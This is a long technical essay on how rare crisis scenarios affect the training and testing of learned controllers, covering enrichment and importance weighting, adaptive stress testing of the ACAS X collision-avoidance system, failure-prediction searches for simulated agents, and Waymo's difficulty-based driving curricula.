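# Rare crisis scenarios in the training and testing of learned controllers

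## What changes when rare crises are added to training and to the test

A learned controller is software that observes a system, such as a car, a power grid or a computer network, chooses an action for it, then observes the result and chooses again. It chooses each action using a policy, a rule produced by training or numerical optimisation that maps observations to actions. Most of the work is routine, and a mediocre policy can handle most of it. Safety depends far more on crisis events, which are rare situations where ordinary behaviour leads to serious harm or loss of service. For example, holding a steady speed is usually fine when a car is on a clear road, but it is dangerous when a sofa lies across the lane.

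Because crises are rare, developers add them to the training material, and often to the test as well. Either change makes sense by itself, but after making both, developers can't safely compare the new controller's score with the old controller's, because the two scores come from different tests.

### How a controller learns, and why it sees few crises

Training and testing both use scenarios, which are concrete situations with a starting state, surroundings and an end condition. For example, a scenario might be ten seconds on a San Francisco street, with the recorded movements of every other vehicle. Scenarios that share a cause, such as a fully blocked road, form a scenario class.

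In imitation learning, the developer records an expert and adjusts the policy until it assigns a high probability to what the expert did in each recorded state. In reinforcement learning, the controller acts for itself, usually in a simulator, receives a numerical reward at each step, and learns by trial and error to increase the expected sum of rewards. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined the two for driving. Their reward only penalized the car for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the road's edge, and the policy learned everything else about good driving from the human recordings.

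Both methods optimise an average over the training scenarios, few of which are crises. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran an automatic filter for rare and difficult situations over 6,391,012 miles of driving logs from Waymo, the robotaxi company. The filter kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, and human reviewers then rejected 70% of what it had found, leaving roughly 0.03% of the original miles. Many of those miles contain awkward situations that would hurt nobody, so true crises must be rarer still.

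Most frames in a driving log show a car keeping its lane at a nearly constant speed, as *RedLight-VLA* (2026) points out. A policy trained to imitate such logs can learn to stop well at a light but fail to pull away again, because the logs contain few launches from rest. Expert recordings also contain few examples of failure or recovery, because good drivers seldom get into trouble, and recording more miles does not correct this imbalance. *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* (2026) adds that a path can lie very close to the expert's and still be unsafe in the same traffic. The recording contains the expert's safe path but no comparison with an unsafe one nearby.

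Reinforcement learning lets a controller experience its own failures, but their rarity still makes learning harder. At each training step, the algorithm runs a batch of scenarios and uses them to estimate the gradient, the direction in which to adjust the policy. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, considered the case where ordinary scenarios contribute nothing to the gradient on average and crises contribute all of it. The ordinary scenarios then add only noise. If crises make up a fraction 10⁻ʳ of the data, the variance of the estimate is at least 10ʳ times what it would be if the algorithm counted only the crises. When crises make up 0.1% of the data, the variance is therefore at least 1,000 times as large.

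The factor of a thousand rests on two assumptions that seldom hold at the same time. One is that gradients are about as large in ordinary scenarios as in crises, which Liu and Feng expect mainly at the start of training. The other is that ordinary scenarios teach nothing on average, which fits better once the controller already handles ordinary traffic. They regard both as simplifications for the proof, and the thousand is best taken as an illustration. The direction of the effect is still hard to dispute, and it implies that as a controller gets safer, it fails less often and so has less to learn from.

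### What a random test misses

A controller's test harness consists of the scenarios, simulator, metrics and pass rules that a developer uses to score it. The natural harness draws scenarios at random from real operation, so that the average score estimates how the controller will do in service, but this sampling can easily miss rare events. If a crisis has a probability of 1 in 10,000 per run, the chance that 10,000 random runs all miss it is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%, which would leave the developer with no information about how the controller handles that crisis.

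A clean record does not prove much either. If the true failure rate is f, a controller passes n independent runs without a failure with probability (1 − f)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives f ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Zero failures in n runs therefore shows only that the failure rate is below about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 10,000 clean runs, the rate may still be 3 in 10,000. Medical researchers use the same bound for drug side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives a warning that also applies to controllers: "zero events detected" does not mean that the drug is harmless, and a reader should ask how thoroughly anyone looked for side effects. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a more general expression for other confidence levels; at 99% the bound is about 4.6/n. The runs must also be independent draws from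 operation, so 10,000 variations on one sunny afternoon do not qualify.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, found this problem in a simulated humanoid trained only to stay on its feet. Their typical agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester drawing starting positions at random would need over 300,000 episodes, more than the agent's entire training, to have a 95% chance of seeing a fall. The numbers are much larger for cars. If a company judges that one at-fault accident outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving, it would have to drive at least 100 million miles to gain reasonable confidence in its car, and by the 3/n bound about 300 million without an accident. Searching deliberately for failures, and using importance sampling to estimate how probable they are, considerably reduces the amount of testing needed.

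Standard benchmarks share the weakness of random tests. A survey, *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), finds that these benchmarks often under-sample the main risks. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) cites a result in which leading driving models were tested on adversarial scenarios such as cut-ins and sudden lane changes. Their collision rate rose to as much as 26 times its value on nuScenes, a widely used test built from recorded drives. The designers of the harder set chose its scenarios for their danger, so this increase does not estimate risk on the road. But it shows that collision rates depend heavily on the mix of scenarios in the test, and a rate reported without that mix is close to meaningless.

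### Enrichment, and the weight that undoes it

The operating distribution p gives the probability p(x) of meeting scenario x in real service, and the distribution q supplies the training scenarios. Enrichment means choosing a q that gives rare scenarios a larger share than p does. In *Lamarck's Driving School*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe that replaying recorded traffic, ordering scenarios by difficulty, and training against adversarial traffic differ mainly in how the developer constructs q.

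To get the extra crises, a developer can show the controller the same logged crises more often, find more in a large archive, or generate artificial ones. Gu, Zhang and Wang (2025) survey artificial crises in *Beyond the Norm* and note that generative models produce typical cases by default, so users have to push them towards the extremes. An adaptive curriculum, as *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) describes, changes q during training in response to what the controller has learned so far.

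Sampling from q changes the quantity that training optimises. If L(x) is the loss on scenario x, random scenarios from operation give the average Σ p(x)L(x), and enriched ones give Σ q(x)L(x). To restore the original average, multiply each loss by the weight p(x)/q(x). The q's cancel:

Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · L(x) = Σ p(x)L(x)

The identity holds if everything that can happen under p can also happen under q. Suppose crises make up 0.1% of operation and half of training. A crisis then gets the weight 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 and an ordinary scenario gets 0.999/0.5 = 1.998, so each crisis counts about a thousandth as much as an ordinary scenario.

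Some developers add rare crises to training but still want a policy that is optimal at the true crisis rate. *FIRE* (2022) describes a learned controller for edge computing, where small servers near the users run their services. The controller decides when to move a service and when to keep a backup. Its training samples server failures more often than they occur and weights every update to correct for the difference. The extra samples only make the estimated effect of failures less noisy.

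Many developers deliberately leave the weight out. An average that counts every failure equally treats a clumsy lane change like a high-speed crash, and crashes barely affect it when they make up 0.1% of the total. Applying the weight would restore that average, so crises would again have little influence, which is the problem enrichment was meant to fix. Lu and colleagues went further than changing the proportions. They ranked driving segments by how likely a collision or near-miss was and trained on only the hardest tenth, which gives the other nine tenths a q of zero and makes exact correction impossible. Every method they tried did best with that training set. But plain imitation trained on only the hardest 1% did significantly worse than imitation trained on everything, since it needs a great many examples to learn good driving.

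There is also some doubt whether the weight has any effect in a large neural network. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs while weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The class weights shifted the networks' decisions early in training, but after enough passes through the data, most of the weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. The likely reason is that class weights matter when a network must trade errors on some examples against errors on others, and a network big enough to fit every training example rarely has to. A replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), reached the same conclusion. Some common training techniques, including L2 regularisation, restored part of the effect. These experiments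 tested the classification of images and sentences, not control, so they are only a reason to check whether the weight works in a controller.

Leaving the weight out can lower the controller's score on common, non-crisis scenarios. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car that encounters icy roads far more often in training than it will in use. It learns that ice is common and drives slowly even in fair weather. A car trained with ice at its true frequency may perform best on average but still be unsafe on ice.

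Their analysis also shows when this conflict arises. If the controller's observations identify its situation, the training shares have no effect on the best action, as long as p and q cover the same situations. For example, a controller that sees a blocked road should stop, however often roads are blocked. Ice is hard to spot in advance, so the best speed depends on how probable it is, and enrichment makes that probability wrong in training. Jiang and colleagues' remedy keeps the enriched scenarios but computes each update from simulated outcomes drawn at the true frequency, given what the controller has observed. This requires a simulator that can be reset to any state, and it requires knowing the true frequency, which is difficult for crises. Even when crises are visible, I would not assume that enrichment has no drawbacks, since the added crises take up some of the network's limited capacity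 and training.

### Two controllers on two tests

The failure rates in this example are made up but plausible. Controller A, trained on ordinary data, fails in 1% of ordinary scenarios and 40% of crises. Controller B, trained with enrichment, fails in 1.2% of ordinary scenarios and 15% of crises. In the old test, 0.1% of scenarios are crises, the share that Waymo found with its automatic filter. A matched update, which adds to the test harness the same scenario classes that the developer added to training, raises that share to 50%.

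| | Ordinary scenarios | Crises | Old test (0.1% crises) | New test (50% crises) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller A | 1% | 40% | 1.04% | 20.5% |
| Controller B | 1.2% | 15% | 1.21% | 8.1% |

Each test score is an average of the failure rates in routine and crisis runs, weighted by how often each occurs in the test. On the old test, A's failure rate is 0.999 × 1% + 0.001 × 40% = 1.04% and B's is 0.999 × 1.2% + 0.001 × 15% = 1.21%, so B looks worse. On the new test, A fails in 20.5% of runs and B in 8.1%, so B looks far better. The ranking flips when crises make up more than about 0.8% of the test.

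Now suppose the developer scored A on the old test last year and scores B on the new one this year. The failure rate rises from 1.04% to 8.1%, which looks like an eightfold deterioration, even though B fails less than half as often as A in crises. Comparing A on the new test with B on the old one would suggest a seventeenfold improvement, which is equally false.

Which controller is safer depends on how much worse a crisis failure is than an ordinary one. In 100,000 scenarios from real operation, B would have about 200 more ordinary failures than A and 25 fewer crisis failures. If a crisis failure does more than eight times the harm of an ordinary one, B is the better choice even though it scores worse on the old test. That threshold is easily exceeded when ordinary failures are jerky braking and crisis failures are collisions.

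The old test would also measure these differences poorly. A random sample of 10,000 scenarios contains about ten crises. Controller A would fail about 104 times and controller B about 121. If each controller is tested on a separate sample, chance alone moves the difference by about 15 in either direction, so a developer could easily see B fail less often than A. Adding crises to the test fixes their shortage, but how many runs to give each part of the test is a separate design problem.

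So both controllers have to run on both tests. Comparing them on the same test then shows the difference between the controllers, and comparing one controller's results across the tests shows the effect of the changed mix. Reporting ordinary scenarios and crises as separate strata, parts of the test set that the developer defines in advance and scores separately, lets anyone calculate the score for any mix. The weight p/q applies here as it does in training. For B's results on the new test, 0.5 × 1.998 × 1.2% + 0.5 × 0.002 × 15% gives back 1.21%. Reweighting works only if the two tests contain the same kinds of scenario in different proportions. It cannot correct for classes that the old test lacked, which a matched update often adds, or for a new simulator or pass rule, which may come with the update.

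### A skill or a set of memorised scenarios

Even four accurate scores do not show what B has learned. It may have learned a general skill, such as slowing down and looking for another way round whenever something blocks the road, or it may have memorised responses to the added scenarios, such as steering left after four seconds at a particular junction with a particular lorry. A matched update makes the two hard to tell apart, because the test crises are designed to resemble those in training. The table would still show 15% for B even if it failed in 38% of crises it had never encountered. A gain on the test scenarios that does not carry over to new scenarios of the same kind is called benchmark overfitting.

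In one of their less compute-intensive searches for failures, Uesato and colleagues retested each finished agent from the starting positions where it had failed during training. The search found no failures for one of the humanoid agents. That agent had learned to handle those starts but still fell from others, so a test built from its old failures would have given it a perfect score.

Separating the training files from the test files guards against the most obvious overlap between them. Lu and colleagues kept all recordings from the same vehicle on the same day in either the training set or the test set, so that the controller could not train on one half of a traffic jam and be tested on the other. Xu and colleagues included cities in their test set that do not appear in the training set. Ye and colleagues, who select training mixes by how well the resulting controllers score, use one set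 of scenarios for the selection and reserve another for the final result. Otherwise, the selection would fit the training mix to the test.

None of these precautions helps if the training and test crises come from the same narrow source. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* warns that methods for steering a generator towards danger may keep producing a small subset of unusual cases, and finds no standard protocol for measuring how much of the range they cover. The survey also calls for closed-loop tests, in which the controller's actions change what happens next. These tests make it harder to succeed by copying a recorded path, but they vary in strictness. In Lu and colleagues' simulator, the test car moved freely while all other traffic repeated its recorded movements regardless of what the car did, so a controller could in principle benefit from memorizing such movements.

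A more demanding check uses a held-out class, a scenario class that the developer uses only for testing, not for training or tuning. If B trained on blocked roads and cut-ins, the developer might test both A and B on a flooded underpass. If B also fails much less often than A there, B has probably learned something general about crises from enrichment. If the two fail about equally often, the improvement from 40% to 15% may be limited to the classes that the developer added.

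## Searching for rare failures in aircraft collision avoidance and simulated agents

Developers need examples of crises to enrich a training set or extend a test, but recorded operation provides very few. Two studies from 2018 search for them in a simulator instead. *Adaptive Stress Testing*, by Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, looked for the most probable ways in which aircraft using ACAS X, a new collision-avoidance system, could still come dangerously close to each other. Uesato and colleagues, at the AI company DeepMind, trained a network to predict which starting conditions would make a simulated car crash or a simulated humanoid fall, then used its predictions to estimate how often those failures happen. The probable failures sought in the first study are different from a failure rate, though the two are easy to confuse.

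### How ACAS X got its logic

ACAS X is the successor to TCAS, the system that large airliners must carry today. Both track nearby aircraft and, when a collision looks imminent, tell the pilot to climb, descend or hold a certain vertical rate. Engineers developed the two systems very differently, as *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes. TCAS projects each aircraft's path in a straight line, then applies a large set of if-then rules written by experts. A small change to a rule can alter the collision risk and the number of alerts in ways that are hard to predict.

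The designers of ACAS X instead described encounters with probabilities, and had a computer find the policy that best balances safety against needless alerts. Their technique, dynamic programming, works backwards from the last moment of an encounter, computing the best advisory for each moment. ACAS X counts as a learned controller because numerical optimisation produced its policy, but it is not a neural network. If a test turns up a bad encounter, the designers have to change the probabilities, the penalties or the surrounding rules, rather than simply add similar encounters to a training set.

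Jet airliners now collide in mid-air about once in 650 million flight hours, so there is little evidence from service about how the remaining collisions would happen. Lee and colleagues worked in simulation and widened the definition of failure to include near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

### Rewarding a probable path to failure

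In adaptive stress testing, a search agent controls whatever the simulator would otherwise leave to chance, such as wind or other traffic. In the ACAS X study, it controlled the pilots' manoeuvres. A statistical model built from US radar data supplied the starting positions for two-aircraft encounters and the probability of each manoeuvre. The simulated pilots always obeyed ACAS X advisories, responding to the first after five seconds and to later ones after three.

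A search that only looked for near-collisions would find plenty of useless ones, because a pilot can nearly always cause one by swerving at the last moment. The reward therefore also favours probable manoeuvres. The agent receives:

- a constant R_E, zero or more, if the run ends in a near-collision;
- −d if the run ends without one, where d is the smallest distance between the aircraft;
- log p(x | s) at every earlier step, where p(x | s) is the probability of the chosen disturbance x in the current state s.

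Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities (log 0.1 + log 0.01 = log 0.001), so the path with the largest sum is also the most probable one. The miss distance d shows which of two harmless runs came closer to failure, so the agent can learn before it finds its first failure. If the gap between R_E and −d is large enough, the agent first looks for a failure and then for a more probable one.

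Part of the simulator's state was hidden because the Federal Aviation Administration supplied the ACAS X prototype as a compiled program. The search agent could neither read the program's memory nor return it to an earlier moment. Lee and colleagues solved this by letting the agent choose seeds, the numbers that start a random number generator. The same sequence of seeds always produces the same run, so the agent can return to any moment by restarting the encounter and replaying the seeds. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of seed sequences and runs more simulations on branches that have produced high rewards, while still trying new ones.

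This tree search starts afresh for every encounter. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a reusable adversary for ships. The adversary steers several vessels towards a ship with a collision-avoidance system, and its reward discourages abrupt changes of course. The simulator combines components from different suppliers, and the components' internal states are hidden, so the adversary uses a recurrent network that retains information from earlier observations. It worked across different traffic layouts and could be adapted to another version of the collision-avoidance system. That would save effort each time a developer updates a controller, though an adversary trained against the old version may be slow to find new kinds of failure.

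### What the searches found in ACAS X

Lee and colleagues found near-collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. When they gave random simulation the same computing time on two-aircraft encounters, it found none.

In several two-aircraft cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot reacted, so a pilot told to climb started from below the other aircraft. Other cases involved very fast turns or descents, a pilot who manoeuvred against the advisory before obeying it, or a sudden dive towards an aircraft that was about to pass safely. Most near-collisions had several causes, and many of the combinations would be extremely rare in real flying.

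The three-aircraft searches found a real design flaw in coordination, one the ACAS X developers already knew about. The systems exchange messages in pairs to settle which aircraft climbs and which descends. An aircraft that receives contradictory messages from the other two normally stays level while they go around it. In some of the near-collisions, all three received contradictory messages and none gained any vertical separation. The ACAS X developers and the TCAS team were both working on the problem.

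A developer who replaces an old controller also needs to know what the new one does worse. Differential adaptive stress testing runs two simulators side by side with the same seeds, one with ACAS X and the other with TCAS. The agent gains R_E if ACAS X fails and loses R_E if TCAS fails. It is also rewarded when the aircraft using TCAS stay far apart. From 2,700 starting encounters, it found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed. ACAS X tends to alert later than TCAS, which avoids needless alerts but leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. With the roles swapped, the agent found 39 paths on which only TCAS failed, often because TCAS reversed an advisory at a bad moment.

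This difference is weak evidence that ACAS X is safer, though Lee and colleagues found it reassuring. They kept the ten best paths from each starting encounter, and paths from the same start may be nearly identical. Counting starting encounters instead gives 10 against 22. If the two systems were equally easy to break, a split at least that uneven would still occur about one time in twenty. Ordinary simulations of up to 75 million encounters provide much better evidence. In those, ACAS X reduced the probability of a near-collision by 17% to 54%, depending on the set of encounters.

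The team reported its findings to the ACAS X developers, and the findings became part of the certification case. That case used random simulations to measure the remaining risk and the searches to show which kinds of failure contributed to it. RTCA, a US aviation standards body, accepted ACAS X in September 2018. The developers did not need to eliminate every failure the searches had found. For instance, they could have made ACAS X intervene earlier against sudden dives, but pilots would then have received more needless alerts.

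The differential method could also test a controller trained with enrichment against its predecessor. This would reveal situations that enrichment had made worse, which an average score could hide. The search has to run in both directions, as it did here, because searching only for the old controller's failures would make the new one look better even if it were no safer.

### A neural network that passed 400 random runs

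*Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) applied the method to a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. In all 400 random simulations, the aircraft ended up close to the centre line. The search agent then altered the images slightly at each step. When it could change each pixel by up to 2.7% of the brightness range, it found no failure. At 2.8% it got the aircraft more than ten metres off the centre line in 26 steps, and at 4% it did so in 11. The random simulations used unaltered images, so their results are compatible with these failures but did not show how little interference the network could tolerate.

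The study also shows how much "most likely" depends on the assumed probabilities. A verification tool chose the most harmful image change of each size, but the likelihood assigned to the change depended only on its size. The study therefore treated a carefully chosen pattern as just as probable as random noise with the same largest pixel change, which greatly overstates the pattern's probability.

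Comparing paths of different lengths causes another problem when disturbances are continuous, because p is then a probability density, whose value depends on the unit of measurement. Julian and colleagues give the 11-step failure a log-likelihood of −98 and the 26-step failure −126, which makes the shorter path look more probable. Their figures match a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1% of the brightness range, with changes measured in standard deviations. If the changes were measured as fractions of the brightness range, each step's log-likelihood would rise by about 4.6. The totals would become about −47 and −6, and the longer path would look more probable.

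### Learning from the failures of weaker agents

Tests of DeepMind's humanoid gave a search less information, because the outcome was only a fall or no fall, without a miss distance. The finished agent also fell too rarely to provide enough examples for training a network to recognise dangerous starting positions. Uesato and colleagues instead used the falls of earlier versions of the agent, which fell more often and, the researchers assumed, for related reasons. These falls were already in the training records, so collecting them required no extra runs.

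Each record contained the starting position, the stage of training, the amount of random noise in the agent's actions, and whether the agent fell. The network learned from these records to predict the probability of a fall. To find a failure of the finished agent, the researchers drew 10,000 random starting positions and ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, repeating both steps until it fell. The predictions can be far too high or too low without harming the search, as long as they rank the positions roughly correctly.

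They did the same for the driving agent, whose starting condition was the shape of the track. The table gives median results for finding one failure. It also gives the number of episodes needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three of its true value 95% of the time.

| Task | Random testing | With the predictor | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a driving failure | 1,000 episodes | 5 episodes | 198 times |
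| Find a humanoid failure | 110,000 episodes | 33 episodes | 3,100 times |
| Estimate the driving failure rate | 11,000 episodes | 750 episodes | 14 times |
| Estimate the humanoid failure rate | 510,000 episodes | 15,000 episodes | 34 times |

The reduction in time is smaller than the reduction in episodes, because training the predictor also takes time. Including that training, finding a failure was 27 times faster for driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid, where the search fell from 77 hours to a little over one.

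Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022), in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, tested the predictor on a simulated car that had learned to brake for an obstacle. When only the starting speed varied, random testing took 10,738 episodes on average to find a failure, and the predictor took 6. With slippery patches on the road, the averages were 22,252 and 36. But they warn that the predictor's quality varies a lot between training runs. Agents don't improve steadily during training, so their early failures may have little in common with their final ones.

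As an alternative, they built a statistical model of the starting conditions behind earlier failures and drew new conditions to test from it. This method needed only 4 episodes on the slippery road but 3,991 on the simpler task. Since both methods used the same training records, a tester would struggle to know in advance which one to trust. Alternating between them worked well on both tasks, with averages of 3 and 5 episodes.

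In the DeepMind study, Uesato and colleagues also ran a small test of enrichment. They trained the driving agent on tracks with sharper turns than those in the test, and its failure probability on the unchanged test fell about 20-fold. Fewer than 20 of the training tracks could have appeared in the test, so memorised tracks can't explain the gain. But they mention this result only in a note on training and don't report how the training affected the car's speed, so the car may have crashed less because it drove more slowly.

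### Turning a search into a failure rate

Random testing takes a very large number of runs to estimate a rare failure's rate accurately. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) states that estimating a failure probability of about 10⁻ʳ with a 10% error takes 10ʳ⁺² random runs. A failure that occurs once in a million runs would therefore take 100 million runs to estimate.

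Importance sampling needs fewer. The tester draws starting conditions from a distribution q that favours dangerous ones and multiplies each failure by p(x)/q(x), the same weight that undoes enrichment. The estimated failure rate over n runs is

(1/n) Σ [p(x)/q(x)] · C(x)

where C(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, for any q that gives some probability to every start from which the agent can fail. A good q only makes the estimate less variable. Uesato and colleagues prove that the best q is proportional to p(x)·√f(x), where f(x) is the probability of failure from start x. Nobody knows f(x), so they used the predictor's output.

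Suppose 1% of starts are awkward and the agent fails in 1% of runs from those starts, but in only one in a million runs from all other starts. The overall failure rate is about 1 in 10,000, so 10,000 random runs would produce about one failure. Under the square-root rule, about half the runs begin from awkward starts, and about 50 should fail. Each failure has a weight of about 0.02, so the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.02 / 10,000, which is also 1 in 10,000 but is based on about 50 failures instead of one.

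A single failure from an ordinary start, however, would have a weight of about 2 and would triple the estimate. A poor predictor is therefore dangerous, because if it rates a risky start as safe, the tester will hardly ever try that start. Most estimates will then be too low, and an occasional one will be far too high. They are still correct on average, but a tester who makes only one estimate can't rely on the average.

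Uesato and colleagues expected this problem to be limited, because a predictor trained on weaker agents usually overstates the risk. They also suggested running random tests alongside the weighted ones and using the random result if it contains several failures, which at most doubles the number of tests. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) draws from a mixture of distributions that limits the weights, and gives a confidence bound along with the estimate. For instance, if a fifth of the runs come from the original distribution, no weight can exceed five.

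Other recent methods try to improve the predictor or reduce the number of runs. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) corrects the predictor as test results come in, but still needs a reasonable predictor at the start. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) is designed to need hundreds of simulator runs instead of the typical thousands. This matters most for detailed simulators, where each run is slow.

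Better estimates also help a developer decide which version of a controller to release. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different stages of training. In up to 500,000 episodes of random testing, 36 versions never failed, so the tester could not rank those 36. Using the weighted estimates, the researchers identified a version more than three times as robust as a random pick from the 36. Taking the last version would have been a poor choice because reliability rose and fell during training.

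### Failures that a search misses or misjudges

A search can find only failures that the simulator can produce. In the ACAS X study, the sensors had no noise and the pilots always obeyed, so no search could have found a near-collision caused by a faulty reading or an ignored advisory. The simulator also left out the effect of the traffic alerts that pilots receive before an advisory. These alerts make pilots less likely to dive suddenly towards another aircraft, so the simulated dives were even less realistic than their low probabilities suggested. In another failure, it was unclear whether real aircraft could reach the starting positions. Someone who knows the operation therefore has to review what a search finds before it goes into a training set or a test.

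The most likely failure may not be the most harmful one. In the ACAS X study, R_E was the same for aircraft that passed 400 feet apart as for a collision. After its first near-collision, the agent searched only for more probable paths, even if a slightly less probable one would have ended in a crash. A developer could make R_E increase with severity, but would then have to decide how much extra harm offsets a lower probability.

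The most likely path to failure may also account for only a small part of the risk. If it has a probability of one in a million and 1,000 other paths each have a probability of one in ten million, the other paths combined are 100 times as likely. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) criticises searches for a single optimum for this reason, and instead trains a generative model to produce many different failures.

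Testing only the scenarios that look hardest can also miss failures elsewhere. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) starts with the hardest tasks but spreads its tests evenly over the rest. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) maps the boundary between success and failure for a car performing manoeuvres such as a J-turn, in which it reverses and then spins round to face the other way. The method adds trials wherever neighbouring conditions give different outcomes. To check the map, the researchers ran all 1,152 combinations of conditions, which is practical only with a few variables because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables.

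A list of failures does not show how often failures happen. Sitorus and colleagues treat finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as separate tasks. The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters, but it ran 2,000 simulations on each encounter and kept the worst result, so this does not mean that pilots face an 18% risk. In almost six million ordinary simulations based on the same radar model, a later version of ACAS X had near-collisions in 0.017% of encounters, about a thousandth of that 18%.

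For the other 82 encounters, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether there were no near-collisions or the search had missed them. The 3/n bound doesn't apply, because it requires independent random runs and each run in a search depends on the previous ones. Developers who train a controller on the failures they have found have to search again, because the new controller may fail in different situations.

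## Training driving agents on a larger share of dangerous situations

Adding dangerous scenarios to training is worthwhile only if the agent drives better in danger without driving much worse the rest of the time. The simplest test is to keep the learning method fixed and change only the scenarios. Researchers at Waymo did this in 2022 with recorded driving, and other groups have since done it with artificial collisions. An alternative is to train the agent in traffic made up of copies of itself, without collecting any rare events.

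### Sorting Waymo's recordings by difficulty

Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues looked through a random sample of Waymo's driving logs for *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* (2022). In about half of the sample, the Waymo car was the only road user moving. In another quarter, other road users were moving but not necessarily close enough to affect the car.

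To give an agent more practice with hard situations, the team needed an efficient way to find recordings of them. Waymo's engineers routinely test new planners, the software that chooses the car's path, by having them drive through replayed recordings in a simulator. The researchers trained a difficulty model on 5,600 cases from these tests in which a planner had caused a collision or near-miss and 80,000 in which it had not. The model predicts from the recording alone whether a planner is likely to cause a collision or near-miss. Because the training cases came from several planners in different areas, the model should learn what makes a situation hard in general.

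Its score runs from 0 to 1 but is not a probability. Simulated collisions were so rare that the researchers had to discard the great majority of harmless cases to get down to 80,000, which makes danger look far more common than it is. They therefore used the scores only to rank recordings. They split the agent's training data, over 14,000 hours cut into ten-second segments, into ten equal buckets from easiest to hardest, and compared three ways of sampling from them:

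- The hardest-tenth scheme uses only the top bucket.
- The steep scheme weights each bucket by the range of scores it spans. The top bucket runs from 0.41 to 0.94 and so supplies about 57% of the training samples, while the easiest supplies about 2%.
- The gradual schedule starts with equal shares and shifts towards the hard buckets. At step t, a bucket with average score m has the weight m + (1 − m) · 0.999975^t. After 200,000 steps, the hardest bucket supplies about 35% of the samples and the easiest about 1%.

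Each scheme used only a tenth of the available data. The difficulty model was trained on recordings made more than six months before the agent's training data. The test segments came from a third period, so the agent could not have memorised them. The main test used a random sample of 20,000 segments, with no enrichment. The table gives averages over ten training runs. Route progress is the distance the agent covered along its route divided by the distance covered in the recording.

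| Training data | Collisions | Left the road | Left the route | Any failure | Route progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All logs | 1.46% | 0.73% | 1.38% | 3.33% | 81.2% |
| Random tenth | 1.50% | 0.67% | 1.34% | 3.28% | 81.1% |
| Easiest tenth | 4.15% | 0.98% | 1.14% | 5.91% | 81.9% |
| Hardest tenth | 1.23% | 0.74% | 1.33% | 3.10% | 78.0% |
| Steep scheme | 1.17% | 0.75% | 1.35% | 3.07% | 80.7% |
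| Gradual schedule | 1.25% | 0.74% | 1.19% | 2.92% | 80.5% |
| Hardest and easiest tenths | 1.28% | 0.65% | 1.18% | 2.94% | 80.0% |

The agent trained on a random tenth of the logs did as well as the agent trained on all of them, so the other nine tenths added almost nothing. Compared with training on all the logs, changing the mix reduced collisions by 14% with the gradual schedule and by 20% with the steep scheme. Both differences are a little over two standard errors, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain.

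Route adherence rose only from 98.6% to 98.8%, and a difference that small could easily be chance. The paper claims a 14% increase, but that figure is the relative fall in the share of segments in which the agent left its route, from 1.38% to 1.19%.

The agent trained on only the hardest tenth of the logs covered 78.0% of the recorded distance, against 81.2% for the agent trained on all logs. Training on only the hardest 1% raised the overall failure rate to 3.66%, which agrees with what Lu and colleagues found for plain imitation. Adding the easiest tenth to the hardest tenth lowered the overall failure rate to 2.94%, though this agent had twice as much data as the others.

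### What the buckets add to the average

The steep scheme and the gradual schedule had similar overall failure rates, at 3.07% and 2.92%, but their results were quite different when Bronstein and colleagues scored each difficulty bucket of the test separately. In both the hardest tenth and the hardest 1%, the steep scheme and the hardest-tenth scheme produced far fewer collisions and failures than the gradual schedule. In the easier buckets, they did no better than the agent trained on a random tenth, and sometimes worse, and they were especially prone to leaving the road or the route.

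Losses on easy segments probably cancelled gains on hard ones, which would explain why the average rate of leaving the route was almost the same under the steep scheme (1.35%) as for the random tenth (1.34%). The gradual schedule gained less in the hardest segments but kept its performance in the easy ones. A developer who cares most about severe crashes might reasonably prefer the steep scheme, even though its average is slightly worse.

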